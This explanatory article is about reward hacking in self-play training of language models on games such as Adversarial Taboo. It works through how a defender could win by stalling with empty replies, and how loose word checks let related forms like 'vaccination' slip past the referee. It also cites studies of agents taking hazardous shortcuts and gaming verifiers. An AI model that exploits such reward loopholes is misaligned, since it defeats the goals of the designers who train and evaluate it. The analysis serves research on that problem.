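# Reward hacking and goal misspecification in self-play reinforcement learning on language games

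## Self-play, language games and rewards for winning

Self-play reinforcement learning trains a program by having it play a game against copies of itself and adjusting it according to who won. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Researchers now apply the method to large language models using language games, in which the moves are utterances and the rules determine a winner. Examples include word-guessing games, haggling, debates, and contests in which one copy sets questions and another answers them. Researchers hope that a model that learns to win these games will also reason or communicate better outside them.

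For self-play to teach a model an intended ability, designers have to write a reward that favours that ability. Goal misspecification means that the written reward ranks some behaviour differently than the designers would. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the written reward while failing to achieve the intended goal or harming it. For example, a model meant to learn about words can win a word game nearly every time without having learned much about them.

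### How the training works

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is already a policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the situation as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or part of a word). An episode is one complete run, which here means a whole game. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and a policy's value is its average return over many episodes.

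With an outcome reward, every move earns 0 until the game ends. Then the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. The reward for winning is the same regardless of how the player won.

A policy-gradient update trains the model on these results. After a batch of games, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens it produced in won games become more probable and those in lost games less probable. The update reinforces a pointless remark in a won game as much as the clue that won it, and only the average over many games separates the two.

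Raw results are also a poor measure of how well a player acted when the game favours one side. Suppose a win returns 1, a loss returns −1, and the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest. That player's average return is 0.2. The algorithm therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected. For the first player, the advantage is 0.8 after a win and −1.2 after a loss.

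### One model in two roles

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. One model plays both sides, with its role given in the prompt. Training on both players' tokens updates the shared weights, making the winner's tokens more likely and the loser's less likely. Because the two roles may have different expected returns, SPIRAL keeps a running average of the return for each role in each game and subtracts it from the actual return to get the advantage.

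Any improvement in one role immediately gives the other role a stronger opponent. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum, because nobody has to prepare harder exercises. It also makes learning less stable, since a move that worked against an earlier copy may fail against the current one. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses the same arrangement for social games and adds a reward for following a required format, in which the model reasons before it acts, so its written reward covers more than the result.

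Many such systems also charge a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and training then maximises

average return − β × KL(model ‖ reference),

where β sets the price of moving away. What the penalty protects depends on the reference. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, use it twice. While their model first imitates games played by GPT-4, the reference is the original model, and the penalty preserves its general language ability. During self-play the reference is the copy that generated the latest games, and the penalty limits the size of each update. Many small steps can still cover a long distance.

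### Why word games

Cheng and colleagues wanted a language game like Go, which a program can play against itself millions of times and whose rules settle every result. They chose Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to make the other say a hidden word. A program can find the winner by checking whether and where the word appears, so no human labels the games. The hidden words come from a list of 50,000 common ones, so the games cover a wide range of topics with little extra effort. Negotiation and red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour) did not suit them because a person or a trained reward model has to decide who did better. Games such as Twenty Questions have a clear result but no adversary.

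In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) generalises the idea. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an exchange of language between players, plus a function that scores each player at the end. He distinguishes this score from the purpose, which is some ability that an observer outside the system cares about. The observer cannot feed their judgement of that ability back into the system, so all the learning has to rely on a proxy inside it.

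In a word game, the observer cares about an intended skill, such as drawing inferences from hints, and the written reward for winning is a proxy for that skill. Cheng and colleagues connect the two by arguing that both players need high-level skills of expression and reasoning to win. This claim covers every way of winning, so a single way to win without those skills would refute it.

### When a reward is hackable

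Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂, an environment, and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) for its value under R₂. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the written one. Then moving from π′ to π improves performance under R₂ but worsens it under R₁.

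Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2, which reverses their order, so the two rewards are hackable as a pair. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so an incomplete reward can be harmless. Their rule of thumb is that the omitted items together must not outweigh the least important item that the reward includes.

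Ties do not count as reversals, so giving the same reward for a clever win and an empty one does not by itself make a game hackable. For the game to be hackable, the empty style of play has to win more often than the clever one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even a careful designer mostly cannot avoid this condition. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. If a weighted coin chooses between these two policies at the start of each episode, changing the weight produces every expected reward between the worst and the best. Any other policy π has the same expected R₁ as the coin at one weight, and the same expected R₂ as the coin at some weight. If those weights differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which unhackability rules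 out. So the weights must be equal for every π, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The coin toss makes this version easy. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that randomise separately at each step, and to any set of policies with some "volume". For finite sets, they find instead that a useful, unhackable substitute reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for the finite-set result, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on a single line. A language model samples its words at random, so the pessimistic theorem is the more natural guide, but the policies one network can reach may not fill out a volume in the required sense.

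Almost any practical reward for winning is therefore hackable, so a designer learns rather little from knowing that a particular reward is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict", and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It means that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and experiments are needed to find out whether training makes such a change.

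The definition assumes a fixed environment, but in a two-player game the environment includes the opponent, who also learns during self-play. The value of a policy π becomes J(π, ν), where ν is the opponent's policy. The definition still applies if ν is fixed, but as ν changes, the ranking of policies under the written reward can change even though the designers' goals have not. For example, constant bluffing earns money against an opponent who always folds but loses money against one who always calls.

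The average score also stops being informative. In a zero-sum game the two roles' rewards cancel in every episode, so a model that plays both roles averages zero throughout training. In SPIRAL the self-play model won 52.3% of its games against a slightly older copy of itself at step 16 and 50.9% at step 384. The average score in self-play therefore doesn't show the classic pattern of reward hacking, in which the written reward climbs while the true reward collapses.

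### Four things that share a name

People use "reward hacking" for at least four different events in games like these.

| What happens | Invented example | Does the written reward rise? | What needs repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The player exploits a bug in the referee | A player who must not say "bread" writes "b-r-e-a-d", and the word check misses it | Yes | The checking program |
| The player wins within the rules but without the intended skill | A guesser with unlimited guesses recites the dictionary | Yes | The rules or the reward |
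| The player learns a skill that the rules reward and the designers would not want elsewhere | A seller in a haggling game invents a rival buyer | Yes | The choice of game, or what the model carries out of it |
| Training breaks down | A player repeats one word every turn and wins no more often than before | No | The learning algorithm |

There is no sharp line between a bug in the referee and a legal but empty win. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, but notes that the categories overlap because rewards and constraints together specify the task. Whether "b-r-e-a-d" breaks the rule or gets around it depends on what the designers meant by saying a word. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) contrasts models that overwrite tests or patch the scoring code with models whose answers satisfy the checker but bypass the reasoning it was supposed to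 test. This distinction still matters for detection, because only tampering leaves traces in the code.

Whether bluffing is a sign of goal misspecification depends on what the designer wanted. It is part of playing poker well, so it is not a fault in a model meant to be a good poker player. But a designer who wanted an honest negotiator and chose a game that rewards lying has misspecified the goal, however well the model plays.

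When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages for each role in SPIRAL, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The researchers call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noise in the gradient. In a transcript, it could easily be mistaken for a model having learned that short answers win. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the terse play won more games.

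Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, because the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines it as the case where a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, steering around obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of ability.

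They also found a verbal case. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for the missing values. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?"

Scoring the bad behaviour with the written reward separates the two faults. If the score is high, the reward was wrong, but if it is low, as with the penalties for following the misleading bot, the reward was fine and the model learned something else from it. A word-game example of the second fault would be a guesser that trains only with honest partners and then believes a liar. Both faults can occur at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward during training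 from exploiting a badly specified task in later use, and observes that the first may often cause the second.

### The dispute

When a model trains without an opponent, more training may not stop it from taking shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small text-based grid worlds that track both an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent should avoid a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took it in both cases, averaging 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. When the researchers trained smaller open models directly on the observed reward, the gap between the two scores widened. They attribute this to the models being competent enough to find a locally rewarding routine early and settling into it before trying anything safer.

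Nobody in those grids was trying to beat the model. Liu and colleagues argue that a player can keep exploiting a weakness in a fixed opponent, but that an opponent that keeps improving takes away the easy wins. Schaul, who is otherwise hopeful about language games, doubts that this is enough because reinforcement learning can correct behaviour in the light of feedback but cannot correct the feedback itself. A learning opponent may find a good reply to a shortcut, if one exists, and stop the shortcut from winning, but if the shortcut is simply strong play under the rules as written, the same pressure will train both copies to use it. The dispute is over whether a learning opponent in practice punishes shortcuts or helps to find them.

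## How a defender in Adversarial Taboo can win with empty replies

In Adversarial Taboo, the game that Cheng and colleagues chose for self-play, one player (the attacker) knows a hidden word and tries to lead the other (the defender) into saying it in conversation. The defender tries to work out the word and declare it before saying it by accident. Talking less lowers that risk, so one safe way to play is to say almost nothing, keep asking for hints, and declare the word once the hints have made it clear. Whether these evasive replies help the defender win depends on the rules, and the game's original designers and Cheng and colleagues wrote different rules.

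### The original game and its judge

Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2021) introduced Adversarial Taboo in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* as practice in conversation between opponents, one hiding an intention and the other trying to detect it. The attacker speaks first, and the players alternate for up to ten turns. The attacker wins if the defender says the target word or a variation of it, such as "bananas" for "banana". The defender may guess the word once, at any point, and wins if the guess is correct. If it is wrong, the game continues. A defender who hasn't guessed by the end must guess then, and a wrong guess at that point results in a tie.

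Yao and colleagues had considered shortcuts. They point out that in ordinary Taboo, where the guesser is a partner who wants to say the word, a player whose word is "memory" can win by asking "Long short-term what?" (long short-term memory is a type of neural network). This trick is much weaker against an opponent, because a defender who can fill in the blank can declare the word instead of blurting it out.

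To keep the conversation meaningful, Yao and colleagues added a judge made of two language models. One, a version of GPT-2, measures how predictable each sentence is, and the judge treats sentences too improbable to be fluent English as invalid. The other, a version of BERT, scores how relevant a reply is to the message before it. The researchers trained the relevance model on Reddit conversations, using real replies as relevant examples and random replies as irrelevant ones. Stock replies appear after all sorts of posts, so a model trained this way could score them as relevant to anything. To prevent this, the researchers thinned out the most frequent replies among the relevant examples.

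Neither model measures how much information a reply contains. A fluent request for another hint is on topic in almost any guessing conversation, and it might well pass both tests. Yao and colleagues leave building a more robust judge to future research, because a small set of rules cannot define what is acceptable in open conversation.

The researchers also simulated games between programs with hand-written strategies, including a mild form of evasion. The attacker asked questions on topics related to the target word, and the defender was a question-answering system that searched Wikipedia. When the defender replied with its best answer each time, unless it was confident enough to use that answer as a guess, it lost 70.8% of games and won 26.1%. The researchers then had it save its best answer for the guess and reply with its second-best if that was relevant enough. Losses fell to 55.7%,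 while wins rose only to 28.5%. Most of the benefit came from turning losses into ties, which rose from 3.1% to 15.8%. A defender built on a different reading model showed the same pattern. Holding back the best answer therefore helped even when the reply had to stay relevant, though no program in this simulation learned to do it.

People did not find the game easy either. Yao and colleagues had a program play the attacker in 50 games against people who did not know they were playing, and it won 60% of them. In another 50 games, against people who knew the rules, the program won 46%, the people won 10%, and the other 44% were ties. Knowing the rules gave these people a reason to say little, but not all of them did so successfully. In one of these games, the word was "mile" and the defender guessed "vehicle". The game continued and ended in a tie.

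### What SPAG changed

Cheng and colleagues call their training method SPAG, short for self-play of adversarial language games. In their version of the game, the person who guessed "vehicle" would have lost.

| | Original game | SPAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check on replies | Fluency, relevance, and whether the target word appears | Whether the target word appears |
| Wrong guess | The game continues | The defender loses |
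| No guess by the last turn | The defender must guess, and a wrong guess ties | The game is a tie |
| Maximum length | 10 turns | 5 turns in self-play |

A program decides each game by matching words. It lists the target word's plural and tense forms, and the defender loses if any of them appears in its ordinary replies. If none does, the program searches for a declaration in the form "I know the word!" followed by a guess. A correct guess gives the defender a reward of 1 and the attacker -1, a wrong guess reverses these rewards, and a tie gives both players 0. The attacker also loses if it says the word.

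Cheng and colleagues don't describe any check on whether a reply is relevant. They prompt the defender for a response "to infer the target word" but don't tell it to keep up a conversation. Without a relevance check, scoring stays simple, but the game loses the rule meant to make empty replies fail.

### What an empty reply is worth

The calculations here come from the rules and some invented probabilities. They are not experimental findings.

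Suppose the defender's guess would be right with probability p. It earns 1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

An evasive reply earns an immediate reward of 0 and lets the defender hear another clue if turns remain. A defender that evades until the end gets a tie, so waiting is worth at least 0. It should therefore never guess while p, its chance of guessing correctly, is below one half. Above one half, it should still wait if the next clue is likely to raise the value of its guess by enough.

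Take a game in which the attacker's clues raise p to 0.2 on the first turn, 0.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. A defender could follow any of these plans:

| Plan | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Guess on the first turn | −0.6 |
| Stall once, then guess | −0.2 |
| Stall twice, then guess | 0.4 |
| Answer properly twice, then guess | 0.134 |

The last plan assumes that each proper answer has a 10% chance of containing the target word. The defender survives both answers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its payoff is 0.81 × 0.4 − 0.19 = 0.134. Stalling has about three times that payoff, although both defenders hear the same clues and interpret them equally well.

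The 10% figure is plausible. The people who did not know they were playing against Yao and colleagues' program said the target word in 60% of games, which is about 9% per turn if the risk was the same on each of ten turns. A defender who knows the rules can be more careful.

More generally, if s is the chance that the defender reaches the guess without saying the word, the payoff is 2ps − 1. Stalling makes s equal or very close to 1, so proper answers are better only if they draw out clues that raise p enough to offset the risk of saying the word. In the example, two proper answers would have to raise the final p from 0.7 to more than 0.7 / 0.81, or about 0.86.

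Proper answers may sometimes draw useful clues from the attacker. In one game printed by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4 plays both roles and the target word is "another". The defender offers "supplementary", and the attacker replies that its word is less formal. The attacker was correcting a particular wrong answer, so the defender could not have got that clue by asking for a hint in general terms. Stalling therefore makes the most sense when the attacker gives good clues regardless of what the defender says.

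Stalling would work even better under the original rules if the judge allowed it. A defender could stall for all ten turns and then make its compulsory guess, and a wrong guess would only tie the game. With p at 0.7 and ties still worth 0, the expected score is 0.7, compared with 0.4 under SPAG's rules. Only the judge prevents this in the original game. SPAG's rule that a wrong guess loses discourages reckless guessing, but it also gives the defender more reason to collect clues first.

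A stalling defender still has to infer the word from the clues, which is part of the intended skill. But the defender avoids the other part, which Yao and colleagues describe as keeping a reply relevant without being led into saying the word. Contrary to Cheng and colleagues' claim about what winning requires, the rules allow a defender to win while saying very little, as long as the attacker keeps talking.

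### When both players say nothing

An attacker who understood its incentives would stop giving useful clues to a defender who stalls. Clues cannot draw the target word out of a defender who never says anything of substance, and accurate clues only make a correct guess more likely. Misleading clues might provoke a wrong guess, but only if the defender is willing to guess.

Suppose, then, that the attacker always makes an uninformative remark and the defender always gives a stock reply and never guesses. Every game ends in a tie. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone:

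- The attacker can say anything it likes, but the defender's reply stays the same and no wrong guess ever comes. The attacker cannot win, and it loses if it says the word itself.
- The defender can start talking, which risks saying the word, or it can guess without any clues. A blind guess is right less than half the time, so it has a negative expected payoff.

Empty replies work only if the stock reply does not contain the target word and a blind guess is right less than half the time. SPAG's list of 50,000 target words easily meets the second condition. The first can fail occasionally, since "Could you give me another hint?" loses if the target is "another" or "hint". But a six-word reply can match at most six of the 50,000 targets. A reply of only punctuation would match none, and the word check that Cheng and colleagues describe would not reject it.

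By the same argument, the value of the whole game is 0. An attacker who says nothing informative can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0 against any defender, and a defender can guarantee the same against any attacker by giving the stock reply and never guessing. So however skilled a player is, it can gain an advantage only if its opponent plays less safely than the rules allow.

A learning attacker could counter this shortcut by withholding clues, which would stop the stalling defender from winning. But then neither player would gain anything from speaking well, and the players would learn even less from the game than before. Other equilibria exist, including some with more conversation, but the calculation does not show which of them, if any, training would reach.

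### The panda game

Cheng and colleagues print a game that closely resembles the stalling plan. The player is LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model that had been trained to imitate GPT-4's games but had not yet done any self-play. The hidden word is "panda". The attacker describes a black and white creature native to China, and the defender says it isn't sure and asks for more clues. The attacker adds that the creature is a symbol of peace and a popular mascot, and the defender asks for another hint. After hearing about zoos and bamboo, the defender guesses "panda" and wins.

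The self-play reward cannot have taught the model to do this, because self-play had not started. The model may have copied the habit from GPT-4 or from ordinary chat, where asking for clarification is polite. It is also unclear from the transcript whether the defender already suspected a panda at the first clue, as most readers would, or was really unsure. But the transcript does show that the model could already play this way when self-play began. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries.

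SPAG's reward formula determines how much the update would strengthen those two requests. Cheng and colleagues divide the result of each game among the winner's utterances, giving more to later ones because they think these have more influence on the outcome. In a game of T turns that the defender wins, its reply on turn t receives

(1 − γ)γ^(T−t) / (1 − γ^(T+1)),

where γ is a decay factor, which they set to 0.8. The panda game has three turns, so its replies have relative weights of 0.64, 0.8 and 1. These add up to 2.44, and the two requests for hints account for 1.44 of that, or 59%. The declaration that actually named the panda receives the other 41%.

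Cheng and colleagues say they scale the rewards so that a win totals 1, but with the denominator in their printed formula, the three replies total 0.83. Replacing T + 1 with T in the denominator makes the total 1. The 59% share is the same either way.

The requests for hints helped the defender by letting it avoid saying the target word while the attacker gave the word away. A training update on this game would make both requests more likely, whatever the researchers wanted the defender to learn.

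### Words that slip past the check

The word check creates a different loophole. In a game from the second round of self-play, the hidden word is "vaccine" and the attacker asks for an effective way to protect people from disease. The defender answers "vaccination". The attacker confirms this and asks what we call the substance injected into our bodies. The defender then declares "vaccine" and wins.

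"Vaccination" is not a plural or tense form of "vaccine", so it does not match the program's list. A human referee might well have awarded the game to the attacker at that point, since the attacker had got the defender to express the idea and say most of the word. The check was even more lenient toward the defender in a third-round game, where the target was "ray" and the program accepted "rays" as correct. The program therefore counted a related form as a correct guess in one game but not as a slip in the other.

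The "vaccination" reply was a good answer to the question, and nothing suggests that the model chose it to beat the check. But a defender that learned which word forms the referee program ignores could exploit that mistake to discuss the hidden word's subject at less risk than the game's designers intended. Stalling does not depend on a mistake by the referee, because the word check works correctly on a reply that contains no relevant words.

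### What limits stalling in SPAG

The model's training signal differs slightly from the game's payoffs. Cheng and colleagues found that training on negative results was unstable and could damage a model's language ability, so they update each role only on games it won and discard ties. A defender who stalls until the game runs out therefore gets no reinforcement for it, and the equilibrium in which both players say nothing produces no wins to learn from.

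The filter also removes the direct penalty for losing. If a defender guesses wrongly, the game goes into the attacker's training set, and the update does not make the defender's guess less likely. This weakens the argument for patience. In the worked example, an opening guess is right 20% of the time and then receives the full reward of 1, so its average credit is 0.2. An opening stall leads to a win 70% of the time under the patient plan, but as the first of three replies it receives only 26% of the reward, so its average credit is 0.18. The guess therefore earns slightly more credit than the stall, even though its expected payoff in the game is −0.6.

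With the denominator as printed, the order in this example reverses, and the averages become 0.11 for the guess and 0.15 for the stall. Under either version, though, answering properly earns less credit than stalling. If the clues are the same and a proper answer carries a 10% risk of losing on each of two turns, the defender wins less often and earns 81% of the credit of a stall.

Cheng and colleagues note that their reward design "naturally encourages the players to interact less to win the game", because it divides the reward for a win among the winner's replies. If that reward totals 1, a defender that wins on its first reply gets the full 1 for that reply, while the first reply in a five-turn win gets about 0.12. Since every stall adds a turn, this discourages long stalling.

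Training was also short, with three rounds of self-play and one pass over the collected games in each. Besides the KL penalty, Cheng and colleagues kept ordinary instruction-following examples in the training objective to preserve general language ability. These constraints make a sudden collapse into stock replies less likely. They don't change which behaviour the game rewards, so a longer or less constrained run might produce a different result.

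### What the games showed after training

During self-play, the average number of turns per game and the average utterance length both fell. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as players using less communication to win. Shorter utterances could mean that stock replies were spreading or that players had learned to make their point quickly. The drop in turns fits quick play better, because a defender who stalls for clues makes the game longer. Neither average distinguishes a short, informative answer from an empty one.

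The printed transcripts give little evidence that stalling spread. Cheng and colleagues include six games from models trained with self-play, and the defender never simply asks for another clue. In the "eclipse" game it answers at length and loses by mentioning a solar eclipse. The closest thing to evasion is in the "ray" game, where the defender twice answers a question about visible light by repeating most of it. That looks more like mutual repetition than a plan, and the attacker's own questions had become nearly identical by then. Six selected games are not enough to show how often anything happened in the thousands that were not printed.

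In their limitations section, Cheng and colleagues say that they had not studied the possible harms of this training enough, and that it "remains unclear" whether the models learned to cheat or bluff. They do not report how often defenders stalled. Their models won more games as training went on, but a win rate does not distinguish wins by stalling from wins by skilful conversation.

Later work has used the same game without settling the matter. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on it, using a method that accounts for how the other player's policy will change in response. They also give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and assign earlier replies a discounted share of the final reward. The method they describe has no step that discards lost or tied games.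 If lost games enter the update, a defender has a direct reason to avoid risky answers, so the incentive from the payoffs should be stronger there than in SPAG.

Wang and colleagues measured how often each model won as attacker and as defender. OpenAI's o3 won relatively often as the defender but struggled as the attacker. The researchers attribute this to o3 being better at interpreting what it is told than at anticipating and manipulating an opponent. The rules could also produce a similar difference, since a defender can wait for clues while an attacker needs the other side to make a mistake. Counting empty replies would help separate the two explanations, but no published study appears to have done this for trained defenders in this game.

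The nearest parallel comes from safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which an attacker writes prompts and a defender tries to answer them safely. If every prompt were harmful, the defender could succeed by refusing everything. To prevent this "trivial defender's strategy", the researchers also have the attacker write innocent prompts that look suspicious. Adversarial Taboo as played in SPAG has no equivalent turn on which an empty reply would make the defender lose.

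## The case that a competing opponent corrects shortcuts

The designers of that safety game had to foresee that refusing everything would win, and then change the rules. Advocates of self-play hope that a learning opponent will make most such repairs unnecessary. A trick that beats a fixed test or a fixed opponent keeps earning reward for the rest of training, but a trick that beats a learning opponent works only until the opponent finds an answer. The model then has to look for something better. They argue that after enough of these exchanges, the model can keep winning only through real skill.

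The hope that a competing opponent will correct shortcuts comes from AlphaGo Zero. It began with random moves and, after three days of playing itself, won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that it learned from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself".

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear example of an opponent correcting a shortcut in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, with no reward for touching the boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected progress to end there, but after 380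 million games the seekers had found that an agent standing on a box could grab it and push itself along. This quirk in the physics let them "surf" the box to the shelter and look in.

The seekers had found what looks like a bug in the simulator, and nobody patched it. Instead, the hiders learned to block it legally by locking every box before they built anything. This defense was incomplete, since the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

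### How SPAG trains its players

SPAG applies the same idea to Adversarial Taboo. Cheng and colleagues used two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither model could reliably follow the rules at first, so the researchers began by training both to imitate GPT-4. GPT-4 played itself once for each of the 30,000 most common words on the list, with a turn limit chosen at random from three to eight. The open models then learned to reproduce the winners' utterances, whether the winner was the attacker or the defender.

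Three rounds of self-play followed. Each round went like this:

1. The researchers froze a copy of the current model.
2. The copy played both sides of one game for each of about 50,000 words.
3. They sorted the games by winner and discarded the ties.
4. They trained the current model on the winners' utterances.

For each role, the training in step 4 maximises the average over won games of

Σₜ [π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)] × cₜ − 0.2 × KL(π ‖ π_old).

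Here yₜ is the winner's utterance on turn t, π is the model in training, π_old is the frozen copy, and cₜ is that utterance's share of the reward for winning. The ratio grows as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to produce the utterance. The full objective gives a weight of 0.5 to each role and to the ordinary instruction-following examples, which come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated with GPT-3.

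In principle, cₜ should measure how much better an utterance did than expected. Cheng and colleagues simplify by assuming that two copies of one model are evenly matched, so every position has an expected result of 0. That can't be right for every position, because a defender who has just heard "black and white", "China" and "bamboo" is well ahead.

This procedure gives the opponent few chances to correct anything. The frozen copy changes only between rounds, so the model faces an opponent with any self-play training only in the second and third rounds. The update also uses only won games, so when a trick stops winning, the only effect is that it appears in fewer training examples and whatever wins instead appears in more.

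Even so, the models became better at the game. Cheng and colleagues tested them against GPT-4 on 168 words for everyday objects, playing each word twice so that GPT-4 took both roles. The models' win rate rose with every round of training. GPT-4 wasn't learning between these tests, so the models must have become better at beating it. When the researchers matched versions of their own model against each other, the defender also improved from round to round.

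But the score counts a tie as half a win and leaves out games in which a player broke the format. A defender that gives stock replies and never guesses therefore scores close to 50% against any opponent. A defender that starts below 50% can raise its score just by saying less.

### How SPIRAL keeps the opponent up to date

In SPIRAL the opponent changes much more often, because each update applies to both players before the next batch of games. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues made 400 updates, each from 128 samples of play. They used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its starting point.

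The model trained on three games. In TicTacToe, both players can see the whole board. In Kuhn Poker, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card, the third stays hidden, and the players can check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which are worth different amounts to each player.

SPIRAL's running average for each game G and role p is called a baseline, b. After each game the algorithm computes

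b(G, p) ← 0.95 × b(G, p) + 0.05 × R(p)

A(G, p) = R(p) − b(G, p),

where R(p) is the result for that role and A(G, p) is the advantage. Suppose the first player in TicTacToe has a baseline of 0.2 and wins. The baseline rises to 0.24 and the win counts for 0.76. For the second player, with a baseline of −0.2, a win would count for 1.14.

The baseline affects shortcuts too. If defenders in some game win 70% of the time because they all use the same trick, the baseline for that role settles near 0.4, and training stops reinforcing the trick on average. Training also doesn't correct the trick until an opponent finds a way to beat it.

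*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction, subtracting the average return for each role. It also adds a cooperative card game, so the players do not always gain at each other's expense.

### Learning opponents against fixed ones

To test whether the opponent's learning matters, Liu and colleagues also trained models against three fixed opponents: a player that chose moves at random, Mistral-Small-3, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. The model trained against Gemini won 0% of its games against that opponent at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model kept winning just over 50% of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

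Liu and colleagues interpret the rise against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent, and the flat line in self-play as a sign that the difficulty stayed constant. Their results on general reasoning tests are better evidence. The model trained against Gemini at Kuhn Poker averaged 33.4% on these tests, about the same as the untrained model's 34.0%, while the model trained by self-play on the same game averaged 43.4%.

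The win rates alone don't show exploitation, because a player that is simply getting better would produce the same rise. For example, the self-play model's average win rate over the three games rose from 12.5% before training to 66.7% at step 384 against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a related model that it never trained against. On Kuhn Poker, it won 37.5% at step 128 and 68.8% at step 384, very close to the record cited as evidence of exploitation.

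Some of the early improvement from 0% may have come from learning to make legal moves rather than from learning strategy. Before training, the self-play games lasted 1.69 moves on average, but the shortest complete hand of Kuhn Poker takes two moves and the shortest win in TicTacToe takes five. Many games presumably ended because a player made an illegal or unreadable move.

The samples also look small, because the self-play model's win rates against Gemini in Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation are all multiples of one sixteenth, as if each came from 16 games. If the 62.5% for the model trained against Gemini also came from 16 games, that model won 10, and an evenly matched player would win at least that many about 23% of the time. The model clearly improved, but it may not have been better than Gemini by the end.

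A direct test of exploitation would match the Gemini-trained player against opponents it had never played. If the player had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to Gemini, it should do much worse against the new opponents than a self-play model with a similar record against Gemini.

Other comparisons give weaker or mixed support. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) studies a card game with hidden hands. With one learning method, training against the current copy of the model gave scores 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points higher than training only against Smart, an opponent that follows fixed rules. The researchers suspect this is because Smart's play kept leading to the same kinds of position. But training against a pool of earlier copies did worse than training against Smart, so a changing opponent was not always better than a fixed one.

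*PillagerBench* (2025) found that self-play could make a player worse against other opponents. TactiCrafter, a language-model agent for team games in Minecraft, played against itself and then faced a built-in opponent. In one game, its average points difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In another, where success depends much more on what the opponent does, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to its own strategies, a fault self-play was supposed to prevent.

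### What an even score leaves open

Any player, strong or weak, scores 50% on average against itself. A score of 50 to 52% against a slightly older copy is therefore consistent with slow improvement, no further improvement, or a bad habit that both copies share and neither exploits.

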